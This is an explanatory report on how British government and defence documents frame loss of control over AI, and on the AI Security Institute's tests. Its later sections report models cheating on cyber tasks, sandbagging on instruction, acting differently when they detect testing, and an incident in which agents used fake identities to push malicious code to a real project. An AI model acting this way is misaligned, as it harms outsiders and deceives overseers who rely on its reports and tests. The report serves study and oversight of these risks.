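# Loss of control over AI in British civilian and defence documents

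## The documents, the departments and the terms

British government documents describe loss of human control over AI in two different ways. *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper from October 2023, lists "loss of control" among the risks of advanced AI, with "potentially catastrophic consequences", but calls the risk hypothetical and hotly disputed. Sixteen months earlier, in its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), the Ministry of Defence sought to win public trust in the "safety and reliability" of its AI and treated unwanted behaviour mainly as a matter of sound engineering and responsible use. The strategy also has a clause on "extreme and even existential risks", so the two documents partly overlap.

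The 2023 paper is about frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT. The defence strategy covers AI of every kind, from back-office software to drones. The two subjects now overlap more. In the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter to staff, defence leaders said they aim to make frontier models available as soon as possible, including for classified work.

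### The terms

Loss of control means a situation in which people can no longer effectively constrain or correct an AI system. It can happen in two ways. In the first, people give control away. Suppose a supermarket lets software order all its stock. Ten years later, the buyers have left, nobody knows how the supplier contracts work, and when the software starts to order badly, the managers find they cannot do without it. In the second, the system itself acts to reduce people's control. For example, a program meant to keep a website online might process an email about its own shutdown and lock the administrator out.

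Official documents use both a wide and a narrow sense of loss of control. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes the risk that human overseers can no longer effectively constrain a system's behaviour, which is wide enough to include the supermarket example. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a Cabinet Office press release, refers more briefly to autonomous AI systems that "evade human oversight", which excludes that example. The House of Lords Library has recorded that experts disagree about when, if ever, the second route will become a significant risk.

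An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or behaves in ways, that its developers or users did not intend. For example, a video app whose makers wanted contented viewers but trained it on minutes watched may end up serving whatever keeps people angry and awake. In the discussion paper, the UK government uses the term broadly enough to include discrimination by biased models, since developers did not intend that either. Misalignment does not by itself mean loss of control, because the makers of the video app can still retrain it or take it down.

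Reliability is how consistently a system does what it was specified to do under stated conditions. A satnav that finds a legal route on 99 out of 100 trips on mapped roads is reliable on those roads, but that figure does not measure its performance on an unmapped farm track. Defence officials also use a broader term, dependability. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) defines it as how much a user can rely on a system to operate safely, securely and correctly in a given context. The same satnav is not dependable for the driver of a tall lorry if its maps leave out low bridges.

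A system can be very reliable and still misaligned. The video app, for example, hits its target every night. If the specification is wrong, testing only against it will not reveal the mistake. How far the defence rules avoid this problem depends on how they define success. The Ministry of Defence defines reliable behaviour by "intended outcomes", which is a little wider than a written specification.

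Assurance means gathering and judging evidence that a system is fit for its intended use. Ordering a survey before buying a house is a form of assurance. The surveyor's damp reading is like an evaluation, which is AI researchers' term for a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The reading is evidence, but the buyer still has to decide whether to buy. This distinction between evidence and decision matters on the civilian side, where much of the work consists of evaluations. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in 2023 that its new institute's tests were not meant to designate any system as "safe".

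Framing is the choice of what a document presents as the problem, its cause and its remedy. For example, two council reports on a dangerous junction could both be accurate even if one attributes the danger to speeding and recommends cameras, while the other attributes it to a bend that hides oncoming traffic and recommends a roundabout.

### The bodies

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the 2023 discussion paper. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak created the department that year, and Andy Burnham broke it up in July 2026, soon after becoming prime minister. Dunlop explains in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that science went to the business department, most digital matters to the culture department, and AI to the centre of government.

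The AI Safety Institute (AISI) began inside DSIT. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it opened on 2 November 2023 and made an earlier team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, permanent. Ministers asked it to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. It is not a regulator, and it takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's press release on the renaming, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced a new team on criminal misuse. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute says its staff have studied more than 30 frontier systems.

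The institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments. The UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* sets out that move and the transfer of AI strategy. It also announces an AI Taskforce in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) runs the armed forces and buys their equipment. Two of its units work together to keep its AI policy coherent. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit writes the policy frameworks, and the Defence AI Centre (DAIC) is the focal point for research and technical questions. The centre also helps suppliers show what their products can do. The MOD's *Launching the AI Model Arena* describes a pilot platform, built with the British company Advai and a government investment fund, on which firms test their models against defence tasks. The MOD's 2026 page *Rapid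 AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* calls the centre the "Defence AI and Autonomy Centre", with the same initials.

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the MOD's research laboratory. When the strategy came out, Defence Online (2022) reported that Dstl had awarded a £7 million contract for AI experimentation to the Northern Irish company Kainos, with two partner firms. Dstl is also one of the links between the civilian and defence sides. When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed AISI, he said it would work with Dstl, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Home Office, SC Media UK reported.

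MI5, the domestic security service, investigates terrorism, espionage and similar threats. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helps organisations prevent and recover from cyber attacks. Since October 2026 it has been working with AISI on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps towards a goal with little human supervision.

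### What kind of document each one is

The 2023 discussion paper has the weakest official standing of the main texts. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's page for it, *Frontier AI* (2023), includes a note that the paper "does not represent government policy". It was written to inform talks at the AI Safety Summit that Sunak hosted that November. Outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, commented on drafts, but the paper does not represent their views either. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* nonetheless presents it as one of three parts of a single report, another of which draws on intelligence assessments.

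*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* followed about a week later and has a firmer status because it is a command paper (CP 960), meaning that a minister formally presented it to Parliament. A command paper states the government's position, and members of Parliament can hold ministers to it, but it is not a law and places no duty on AI companies. The paper repeats the worry about losing control but attributes it to "some experts". The Ministry of Defence has also produced a command paper on AI, *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024, CP 1023), which answers a Lords committee that had examined AI in weapon systems.

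The 2022 strategy is a more ordinary kind of official policy. The Ministry of Defence published it as a policy paper, and Hansard, the record of Parliament, contains the statement announcing it. Its main readers are inside the department, and the text includes a request for all senior defence leaders to read it and pass it down. The conditions of release in the copy that the ministry deposited in Parliament allow only government and the ministry to reproduce it without further authority. The strategy sets out general direction and promises, while the detailed rules are in other documents, including a companion policy, the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible* (2022), which contains the department's ethical principles for AI.

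*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* turns those principles into instructions. It is one of the Joint Service Publications, the MOD's internal rulebooks, and is usually called JSP 936. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record that the department had already issued it internally, and the public version dates from that November. It applies to all MOD staff and covers a system from the first idea to disposal. In it, "must" marks a requirement and "should" marks recommended good practice.

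The directive is less strict than that sounds. In a cover note, the Ministry of Defence describes it as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist. Teams that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it, provided they assess and manage the added risk. The rules also affect suppliers through their contracts, since the ministry's teams must demand evidence of competence from them. Each major part of the department has to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to ensure the rules are put into practice. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports on these officers' work.

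| Date | Document | Issued by | Kind | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | National AI Strategy | UK government | National strategy | Johnson, Conservative |
| June 2022 | Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy | Ministry of Defence | Departmental strategy | Johnson, Conservative |
| June 2022 | Ambitious, Safe and Responsible | Ministry of Defence | Departmental policy | Johnson, Conservative |
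| October 2023 | Frontier AI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Discussion paper, not policy | Sunak, Conservative |
| November 2023 | Introducing the AI Safety Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Command paper (CP 960) | Sunak, Conservative |
| February 2024 | Response to the Lords committee on AI in weapons | Ministry of Defence | Command paper (CP 1023) | Sunak, Conservative |
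| November 2024 | Dependable AI in Defence (JSP 936), Part 1 | Ministry of Defence | Internal directive | Starmer, Labour |
| February 2025 | Renaming of AISI | UK government | Press release | Starmer, Labour |
| 2025 | Strategic Defence Review | UK government | Defence review | Starmer, Labour |
| 2025 | Laying the Groundwork | Ministry of Defence | Departmental report | Starmer, Labour |
| June 2026 | Putting AI at the heart of UK Defence | Ministry of Defence | Letter to staff | Starmer, Labour |
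| July 2026 | Machinery of Government changes | UK government | Fact sheet | Burnham, Labour |
| October 2026 | Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks | Cabinet Office | Press release | Burnham, Labour |

### Why wording alone proves little

The discussion paper has the most alarming language but is not binding, whereas MOD staff have to follow the directive, which is the driest text in the table. This is a reason to be careful when comparing their wording. A discussion paper can describe a possibility that some of its reviewers doubt. A directive needs requirements that a project team can meet and a senior officer can check, and "do not lose control of the AI" is hard to check. Two officials with the same beliefs about the danger would therefore write differently if one were drafting a discussion paper and the other a directive. The two command papers make a fairer comparison,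 although CP 1023 is a reply to a committee, so the MOD did not choose its subject.

Some of the contrast between the defence strategy and the discussion paper may reflect their dates, 2022 and 2023, rather than their departments. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two, in November 2022, and DSIT did not exist when the MOD wrote its strategy. JSP 936 helps separate the effect of date from that of department because the MOD issued it after both texts, and its cover note mentions the rapid advances of 2023. Both earlier texts appeared under Conservative governments, so a change of party does not explain the difference between them.

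Much defence writing is also not public. The Ministry of Defence's *Joint Service Publication (JSP)* page says that not all of these rulebooks are online. The public version of JSP 936 replaces references to wider internal rules with the phrase "extant internal policy", and the first guidance on applying the directive went only to staff. So if a published defence text doesn't mention a particular danger, that is weak evidence that nobody in the department has thought about it.

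## How the 2023 discussion paper explains loss of control

Loss of control is the last of the three groups of risk in the discussion paper, after harms to society and deliberate misuse. The UK government says it can happen either because people give control away or because AI systems act to reduce human control. Officials add that an AI system could gain more control more easily if people had already given it a lot.

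### Handing over decisions

The argument starts from what was already happening in 2023. Recommendation algorithms were increasing the consumption of extremist content. Medical software had misdiagnosed patients in the United States and recommended the wrong prescriptions. Organisations kept giving such systems more work, often because the systems were cheaper than people or did the job at least as well.

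As AI improves, competition gives firms more reason to use it, and people's habits of mind also encourage them to use it. Officials cite a Deloitte survey in which 43% of generative AI users wrongly believed it always gave factually correct answers, and 38% believed it was unbiased. People also tend to defer to machines, to welcome answers they already agree with, and to treat chatbots as if they were human.

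Once much of the economy runs on AI, putting people back in charge becomes expensive. It may also be risky, because AI can change complex systems, such as finance, in ways that nobody fully understands. By this stage AI could be steering society against its long-term interests, even though no developer meant it to. Many people might see this happening and still fail to stop it, which officials compare to climate change.

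No step in this argument requires a machine with its own aims, but the evidence is weaker for the later steps. Officials cite surveys and documented failures for the early steps. For the last step, from heavy dependence on AI to a society that cannot change course, they mostly cite essays that imagine how this might happen, such as *What Failure Looks Like*.

The civilian account includes ordinary reliability problems from its first examples, which also makes its contrast with defence less neat. Officials use "misaligned" to describe software that misdiagnoses, which an engineer would normally call unreliable. They cite a 2022 paper entitled *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* for that claim, and one of their medical examples comes from an article on how IBM's Watson system "overpromised and underdelivered".

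Better reliability would not prevent loss of control by this route, and might even speed it up. A hospital whose scan-reading software is right 99 times in 100 has more reason to stop training radiologists than one with poor software. Testing the software against its specification would not reveal how much the hospital depended on it.

### Systems that reduce human control

The other half of the explanation, in which an AI system actively reduces human control, is more controversial. Officials write that the system would need both the disposition to do this and the capability to succeed "in the face of countermeasures".

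A bad actor could supply the disposition by giving a system a goal such as self-preservation. Officials mention terrorists and note that some people regard advanced AI as humanity's natural successor. Safeguards may not help much, because bad actors could remove them. A footnote adds that if a safeguard also limits what the AI can do, whoever removes it may end up with a more capable system than the people who kept it.

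Unintended goals could also produce the disposition without any such instruction. Developers generally cannot write a complex goal into code. Instead, they train a system to score well on measures derived from human preferences, and it learns what they want only approximately. Suppose a company trains an AI agent to keep customer complaints low, and the agent learns to make the complaints form hard to find. Its goal is now close to the company's but not the same. By 2023, researchers had observed many cases of unintended goals in the laboratory.

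Many such goals are easier to reach when people have less control. The complaints agent will do better if nobody can restore the form or retrain the agent. Officials cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) for this step. A future system that consistently did whatever advanced its goals might therefore work against its managers, even if nobody told it to and it had no special wish for power.

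The word "consistently" is important because a system can have the wrong goal without pursuing it by every available means. The laboratory studies are better evidence for wrong goals than for that kind of pursuit. Officials leave open how plausible these scenarios are. They report that some researchers doubt anyone can judge this, while others see the scenarios as the default result of the way AI is developing.

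This half of the account also involves reliability. Two of the laboratory studies are about "goal misgeneralisation". The paper's glossary defines misgeneralisation as what happens when a system trained to do well in one setting does badly in a new one, and gives the example of a model that has seen mostly white cats and labels a black cat a dog. Engineers will recognise the problem from products that fail outside their test conditions. The loss-of-control argument adds the case of a system that stays competent in the new setting but uses its competence for the wrong end.

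### What models could do in 2023

Officials wrote that frontier AI already showed "early signs" of three capabilities: manipulation, cyber offence, and the ability to copy itself and adapt. They judged that none was yet enough to pose significant risks.

They had most evidence on manipulation:

- A companion chatbot based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, quickly built trust and intimacy with its users. One of them described themselves as "happily retired from human relationships".
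- Language models tended to answer as though they shared the user's stated views, and larger models did this more than smaller ones.
- In simple deception games, models could keep up a coherent lie, and the larger ones lied more persuasively.
- In an online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a model that favoured one side. In a later survey they agreed with the model's opinion considerably more often.

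All of this is evidence of ability. None of it shows a model trying to gain influence for itself.

According to the paper, a system capable of cyber offence could exploit software weaknesses to get hold of money, computing power and critical infrastructure. The evidence comes mostly from the paper's chapter on misuse, where the attackers are people using AI as a tool, so it is weaker support for a claim about AI acting alone.

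A system that could copy itself, keep itself running and adapt across the internet would be much harder to control. Officials wrote that no AI system could do this in 2023, but that AI agents could perform some of the relevant tasks. They based this on tests by the research group ARC Evals of four agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. According to another footnote, those agents were inconsistent at listing the top ten BBC news stories and failed to work out whom a company had recently hired.

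These findings describe the models of autumn 2023. Agents have since become far more capable, and AISI now tests for some of the same abilities directly.

### How strongly officials put it

Almost every claim about loss of control in the paper comes with a qualification. The main ones are these:

| Claim | Qualification in the paper |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI may seek influence, with potentially catastrophic consequences | "although this is contested" |
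| Loss of control is a real possibility and could be permanent | The likelihood "remains controversial", and many experts think it "very low" |
| AI systems may actively reduce human control | Experts "significantly disagree on how likely it is", and those who think it likely disagree about when |
| Current models have some of the relevant capabilities | They are "not sufficient to pose significant risks", and some argue that sufficient ones will probably never exist |
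| AI may come to match people at most tasks | "Many, if not most" other researchers do not expect this within twenty years |

The discussion paper refers to "many experts" on both sides of the debate over loss of control, without giving numbers for either. Its footnotes cite more support for the worried side, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction signed by over 100 AI professors and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. They cite only one magazine article for the view that the likelihood is very low or that the topic distracts from present harms.

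For loss of control to be catastrophic, officials think AI would also have to "be given or gain" control over something that affects a great many people, such as the armed forces or finance. They call the risk "hypothetical and hotly disputed" in the next sentence, so the phrase most naturally applies to the catastrophic outcome. But they describe the handing over of decisions to flawed systems as already under way.

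The words "given" and "gain" correspond to the two routes. In the military case, defence ministries largely decide whether to give AI such control, so the civilian account of catastrophe depends partly on rules that DSIT did not write.

In the paper's introduction, officials write that the "overarching risk", above all these dangers, is a loss of trust in AI that would permanently deny people its benefits. The Ministry of Defence had a similar concern about public trust in 2022.

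### The worry in the 2021 strategy

British ministers had raised this concern in writing two years earlier. They said in the *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, that they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. The same passage covers nearer-term dangers, such as deepfakes and attacks on infrastructure, and "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself". The passage does not explain how any of this would happen, so the causal argument was new in 2023.

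Under the strategy, the MOD was to publish details of how it would adopt and use AI. Government was also to work with national security, defence and leading researchers on how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". Central government would work with the security services to consider AI, including more general AI, as a top-level security issue.

Ten months later, the UK government published a progress report, an update to its *National AI Strategy* (2022) subtitled "AI Action Plan". It lists the MOD's new strategy, its ethics policy and the launch of the Defence AI Centre, but does not mention non-aligned AI or work on catastrophic risks. The omission doesn't prove that nothing happened, because work with the security services might well be left out of a public report. Still, by mid-2022 there was a public record of progress on defence's responsible use of AI and none on catastrophic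 risks. ChatGPT and DSIT both came later, so neither can explain this difference.

### The two companion papers

The discussion paper came out with two annexes, and they treat loss of control very differently.

*Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) is by the UK's Government Office for Science, which consulted more than 50 experts. It too carries a notice that it is not government policy. Its central judgement is that there is "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, although many experts think one highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, an AI model would first need some control over systems such as weapons or finance, and then the ability to manipulate them while making people's countermeasures ineffective.

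The science office sets out three pathways to catastrophe:

- *Misalignment.* A highly capable system pursues its goal in a way that harms people, and it can avoid correction or being switched off.
- *Single point of failure.* One company wins the race, its model comes to control several key systems or to underlie the models that do, and those systems fail in unexpected ways.
- *Overreliance.* People become irreversibly dependent on systems they do not fully understand.

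The science office's paper also sorts future risks more finely than DSIT's, listing poor performance, loss of human control and overreliance separately. DSIT's paper connects all three in its argument about handing over decisions, which starts with poor performance and ends in dependence. Someone working from the science office's list could fix poor performance and reasonably believe that they had not addressed loss of control, but DSIT's paper makes the two harder to separate.

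The annex also covers remedies in more detail. The technical ones include limits on the tools a model can use, tripwires that shut a system down when it behaves unexpectedly, and measures to stop a model evading its limits. Experts disagreed about whether these would work, and especially about whether anyone could design a reliable off switch for a system that might develop a goal of avoiding shutdown. The annex suggests that governments could require developers to report large training runs and carry out safety assessments.

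One of the discussion paper's five fictional scenarios for 2030 shows why the science office did not want to rely on tests alone. In it, a company releases a system it calls AGI, and the system passes the agreed checks. The evaluators still cannot tell whether their results reflect the system's real behaviour or it has recognised the test and is hiding something.

In this annex, the science office warns that many experts who expect AGI soon have a commercial interest in it, which is a reason to discount the views of the company heads in DSIT's footnote. It also thanks officials from the Ministry of Defence, GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre, among others, for their help, so some people in the MOD knew of this account of AI risk before it was published, whether or not they agreed with it.

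The other companion paper, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, draws on intelligence assessments. It does not use the phrase "loss of control". The closest passage says there will almost certainly be unanticipated risks, including some "that result from lack of predictability of AI systems". The paper mainly covers what criminals, terrorists and other hostile people could do with generative AI over the following 18 months. It rates full automation of computer hacking by 2025 as unlikely, which on its scale means a probability of 25 to 35%.

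The annex defines a threat as a malicious risk "involving an actor with intent", which leaves no obvious place for a system that simply goes wrong. It also covers only a short period and excludes military risks. It therefore doesn't show that the intelligence agencies looked into loss of control and dismissed it. Both of the other papers give control over military systems or weapons as an example of what catastrophe would require, but the one paper that used intelligence assessments did not cover military AI.

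### The summit at Bletchley Park

The AI Safety Summit followed on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the press release that launched the three papers, the UK government described loss of control as a risk that systems "may act autonomously in a way that does not align with our intentions". This description omits the slow handover of decisions to AI systems.

The idea of people handing control to AI also came up at the summit itself. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises a roundtable on loss of control, chaired by Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister. Participants thought existing AI was relatively easy to control because it needed human prompting, usually failed at long plans and could do little in the real world. They expected future models to improve in all these respects. They also agreed that people should not hand certain decisions to AI, and that society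 had to work out how to avoid relying on it too much.

The roundtable went further than DSIT's discussion paper, which had called only for more research and international cooperation. According to its summary, greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier AI development, or "potentially even a pause", might be suitable while safety research continued. Whether this would help would depend on governments' ability to stop bad actors getting round it. Britain published the summaries as chair of the summit and not as its own policy, so the remark about a pause does not show what British ministers wanted.

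The summary is also not independent support for the British papers, because its sentence on existential threat matches one in the science office's annex almost word for word, including the phrase "insufficient evidence to rule out".

In a separate summit session on the role of scientists, led by the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, participants called for "non-removable off switches" and said that AI researchers had a lot to learn from safety engineering.

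Governments at the summit, including those of the United States and China, also signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on frontier AI. It is a diplomatic text and has no legal force. Before the summit, the Birmingham researcher Nicole Wheeler had called the plan for an international statement promising, but not a concrete step towards regulation. Her comment appears in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, which collects scientists' responses to the papers and to the speech Rishi Sunak gave on the day they came out.

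### What experts objected to

Several of those scientists thought the topic was a distraction. Mike Cook of King's College London said that "emotive claims" about extinction and chemical weapons drew attention away from harms already happening. Kerry McInerney of Cambridge warned against dismissing bias and misinformation as mere "social harms". But Brent Mittelstadt of Oxford was relieved that the papers covered near-term risks more than the build-up to the summit had suggested.

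Officials partly anticipated this complaint in the discussion paper. They answer that the risks need further research "regardless of likelihood", since they can interact and make each other worse. The science office gives a better answer in its annex, arguing that work on today's harms is good preparation for some future ones and that neglecting clear near-term risks for unpredictable later ones would be "inefficient". This is convincing for the handover route, because the misdiagnosing software is both a present harm and the first step. It is less convincing for AI that actively resists control, because a hospital could fix its diagnostic software without learning much about such resistance.

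Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath made a more technical objection. Some researchers feared that larger models would suddenly acquire new and dangerous abilities. His group's research attributed the apparent new abilities to a model's ability to complete a task from a few examples, combined with memory and skill with language. He concluded that models had no hidden ability to reason, that users could control them, and that making them bigger was unlikely to change this. Officials cite the research in their chapter on the limits of AI, as one side of an open debate. If correct, it would undercut the claim that systems could become capable enough to resist people. It would not affect the argument about people handing control to AI, since people can come to depend on software that does not reason. His conclusion was also about the models of 2023, and later progress has weakened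 it.

Others thought the government was right to raise the subject. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey said that powerful AI needed to be aligned with human interests and that "nobody knows how to do that yet". Stuart Armstrong said his company, which works on this problem, had made substantial progress. He also described the report as making "the bold claim" that frontier AI may pursue its own goals and destroy humanity, which is much stronger than anything officials had written. Wheeler did not think the risks were over-hyped and argued that safeguards had to come well before anyone was certain that superintelligence was near.

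Kieran Zucker, who works on health data at the University of Leeds, raised two points that the papers do not really answer. Zucker argued that most of the risks attributed to frontier AI applied equally to the narrower products that companies were already selling, which the government had left out. Zucker also said that the government's proposals would identify problems over time but included no mechanism to limit the harm once somebody had found one.

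## How the AI Safety Institute made loss of control something to test

In the discussion paper, officials had called for more research on loss of control. About a week later, ministers founded the AI Safety Institute to do some of that research, and gave it a mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment" and wrote that the institute would move the discussion from "the speculative and philosophical" towards the scientific and empirical.

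Minimising surprise is a narrower aim than preventing harm, because a government could know exactly what a dangerous model can do and still have no way to stop a company from releasing it.

### The 2023 mandate

Evaluation was the first of the institute's three functions, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed four likely priorities for the early tests:

- *Dual-use capabilities.* How much a model could help someone commit cyber crime, obtain weapons or run a disinformation campaign.
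- *Societal impacts.* Psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, bias, discrimination and damage to democracy.
- *System safety and security.* How well a model's safeguards hold up when people attack them.
- *Loss of control.* Whether human overseers might no longer be able to constrain systems that are "increasingly capable, autonomous, and goal-directed".

For loss of control, officials wanted to test whether a system could deceive its operators, copy itself without help, or adapt when people tried to intervene. They also considered tracking how well AI could be used to build more powerful AI, which might lead to very fast progress.

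All of these are abilities of the AI system. The discussion paper also included an argument about people slowly handing over decisions to AI, but the mandate contains no loss-of-control test for that. This is partly because testers can examine a model in a laboratory, but would have to study a hospital to learn how much it depends on its software. Still, the chosen tests cover only the more disputed half of the 2023 account of the risk.

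Officials said that evaluations were not a pass/fail test, and warned that they might not reveal everything a model can do or prove that its safeguards work. If testers fail to get a model to do something, they may simply have asked in the wrong way. This is a good reason for the institute's refusal to designate any system as safe. The institute also has no regulatory powers and no say over releases, but those are separate political choices. Officials still hoped that the tests would act as an "early warning system".

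### From a worry to a score

The discussion paper had said that a system would need both the capability and the disposition to reduce human control, so testers have to examine both. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes testing whether models will misbehave as "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing what they can do. One difficulty is that a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

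AISI began by testing models' abilities, including self-replication. It built RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations based on what a system would need to do to copy itself across the internet. The system would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtain computing power, copy itself onto the new machines and keep running there. In one task, an agent tries to buy computing time from a cloud provider, and in another it tries to pass the identity checks that financial services carry out on customers. The score is the share of attempts that succeed, and testers normally run each task ten times per model.

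In December 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there.

The tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would require several successes in a row without anyone noticing, so a score of 60% does not mean a 60% chance that a model could escape onto the internet. If a model had a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages, it would pass all four in about 13% of attempts (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). This is only an illustration, since real stages are harder and a system might try many times. AISI judged in 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It also cautions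 that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate itself in practice or that it would try to without being told.

Models also got better at long tasks in general. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that take a human expert an hour or more, but by mid-2025 they completed over 40% of them. These results are relevant to loss of control, though they don't measure it, because participants at Bletchley had given models' failure at long plans as one reason why existing AI was easy to control.

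AISI also tested for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly in a test. A model that hid its abilities would make the scores in all the other tests too low. Some models could sandbag when researchers told them to. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests for models that did it unprompted. It found no model that reasoned about underperforming on purpose, although a few noticed that they were in a test and acted differently. The result is reassuring but far from conclusive, because the search could have missed a model that sandbagged without writing about it.

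The *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes some evidence about people handing over control, but under societal impacts. AISI examined over 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI agents to financial services, and graded them by how much they let an agent do on its own. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let agents carry out transactions as well as read data. The study doesn't cover how many firms use the tools or whether those firms could manage without them, but it is still closer to the supermarket example than anything in AISI's chapter on loss of control.

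### What models do without being asked

AISI's later work deals more with models' tendencies. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed case of sabotage. Two Anthropic models often refused to take part in some of the work, which a developer may not want either but can at least see.

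Cheating was more common. AISI ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic through cyber security tasks, 475 times each, and counted as cheating any shortcut that broke the rules or went outside the task. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When AISI asked the models about their conduct afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

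More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. UK AISI concluded that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, not just on how capable it is. This suggests that cheating won't necessarily become more or less common as models improve.

### The July 2026 test

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. The institute had been running a cyber security exercise in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

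In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to see the models' full abilities. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the set-up made the exercise appear to the agent to be unsolvable within the rules, but AISI saw the same kind of behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

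Whether this counts as loss of control depends on which part of the incident is considered. The behaviour began on 25 July and nobody constrained it for up to three days, but staff stopped it quickly once they noticed. The incident is good evidence that a model may adopt harmful means to an assigned goal without anyone telling it to, a claim that officials could support only with laboratory studies in 2023. It doesn't show a system working to keep people from correcting it, because no agent tried to attack AISI's own systems or resist being stopped.

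AISI then investigated whether the case was a one-off. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 similar simulated scenarios and tested eight models in them. Mythos 5 reached the last stage of its attack on an outside party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 0% to 8%. In a separate reconstruction of the incident, Mythos 5 often continued its attack in circumstances where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm a real person. The researchers suspect that the cause is training that favours finishing tasks, but they did not have enough information about the training to confirm this.

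GPT-6 Astra usually stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its behaviour might differ in a real setting. Anthropic's newer models attacked rarely or never, but they were also much quicker to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models had improved or had only become better at recognising a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on this point.

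Anthropic first responded that the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about how to test capable agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October the company published its own study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside AISI's. Anthropic confirms in the study that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, and notes that the safeguards it uses on publicly released models were off. The company called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

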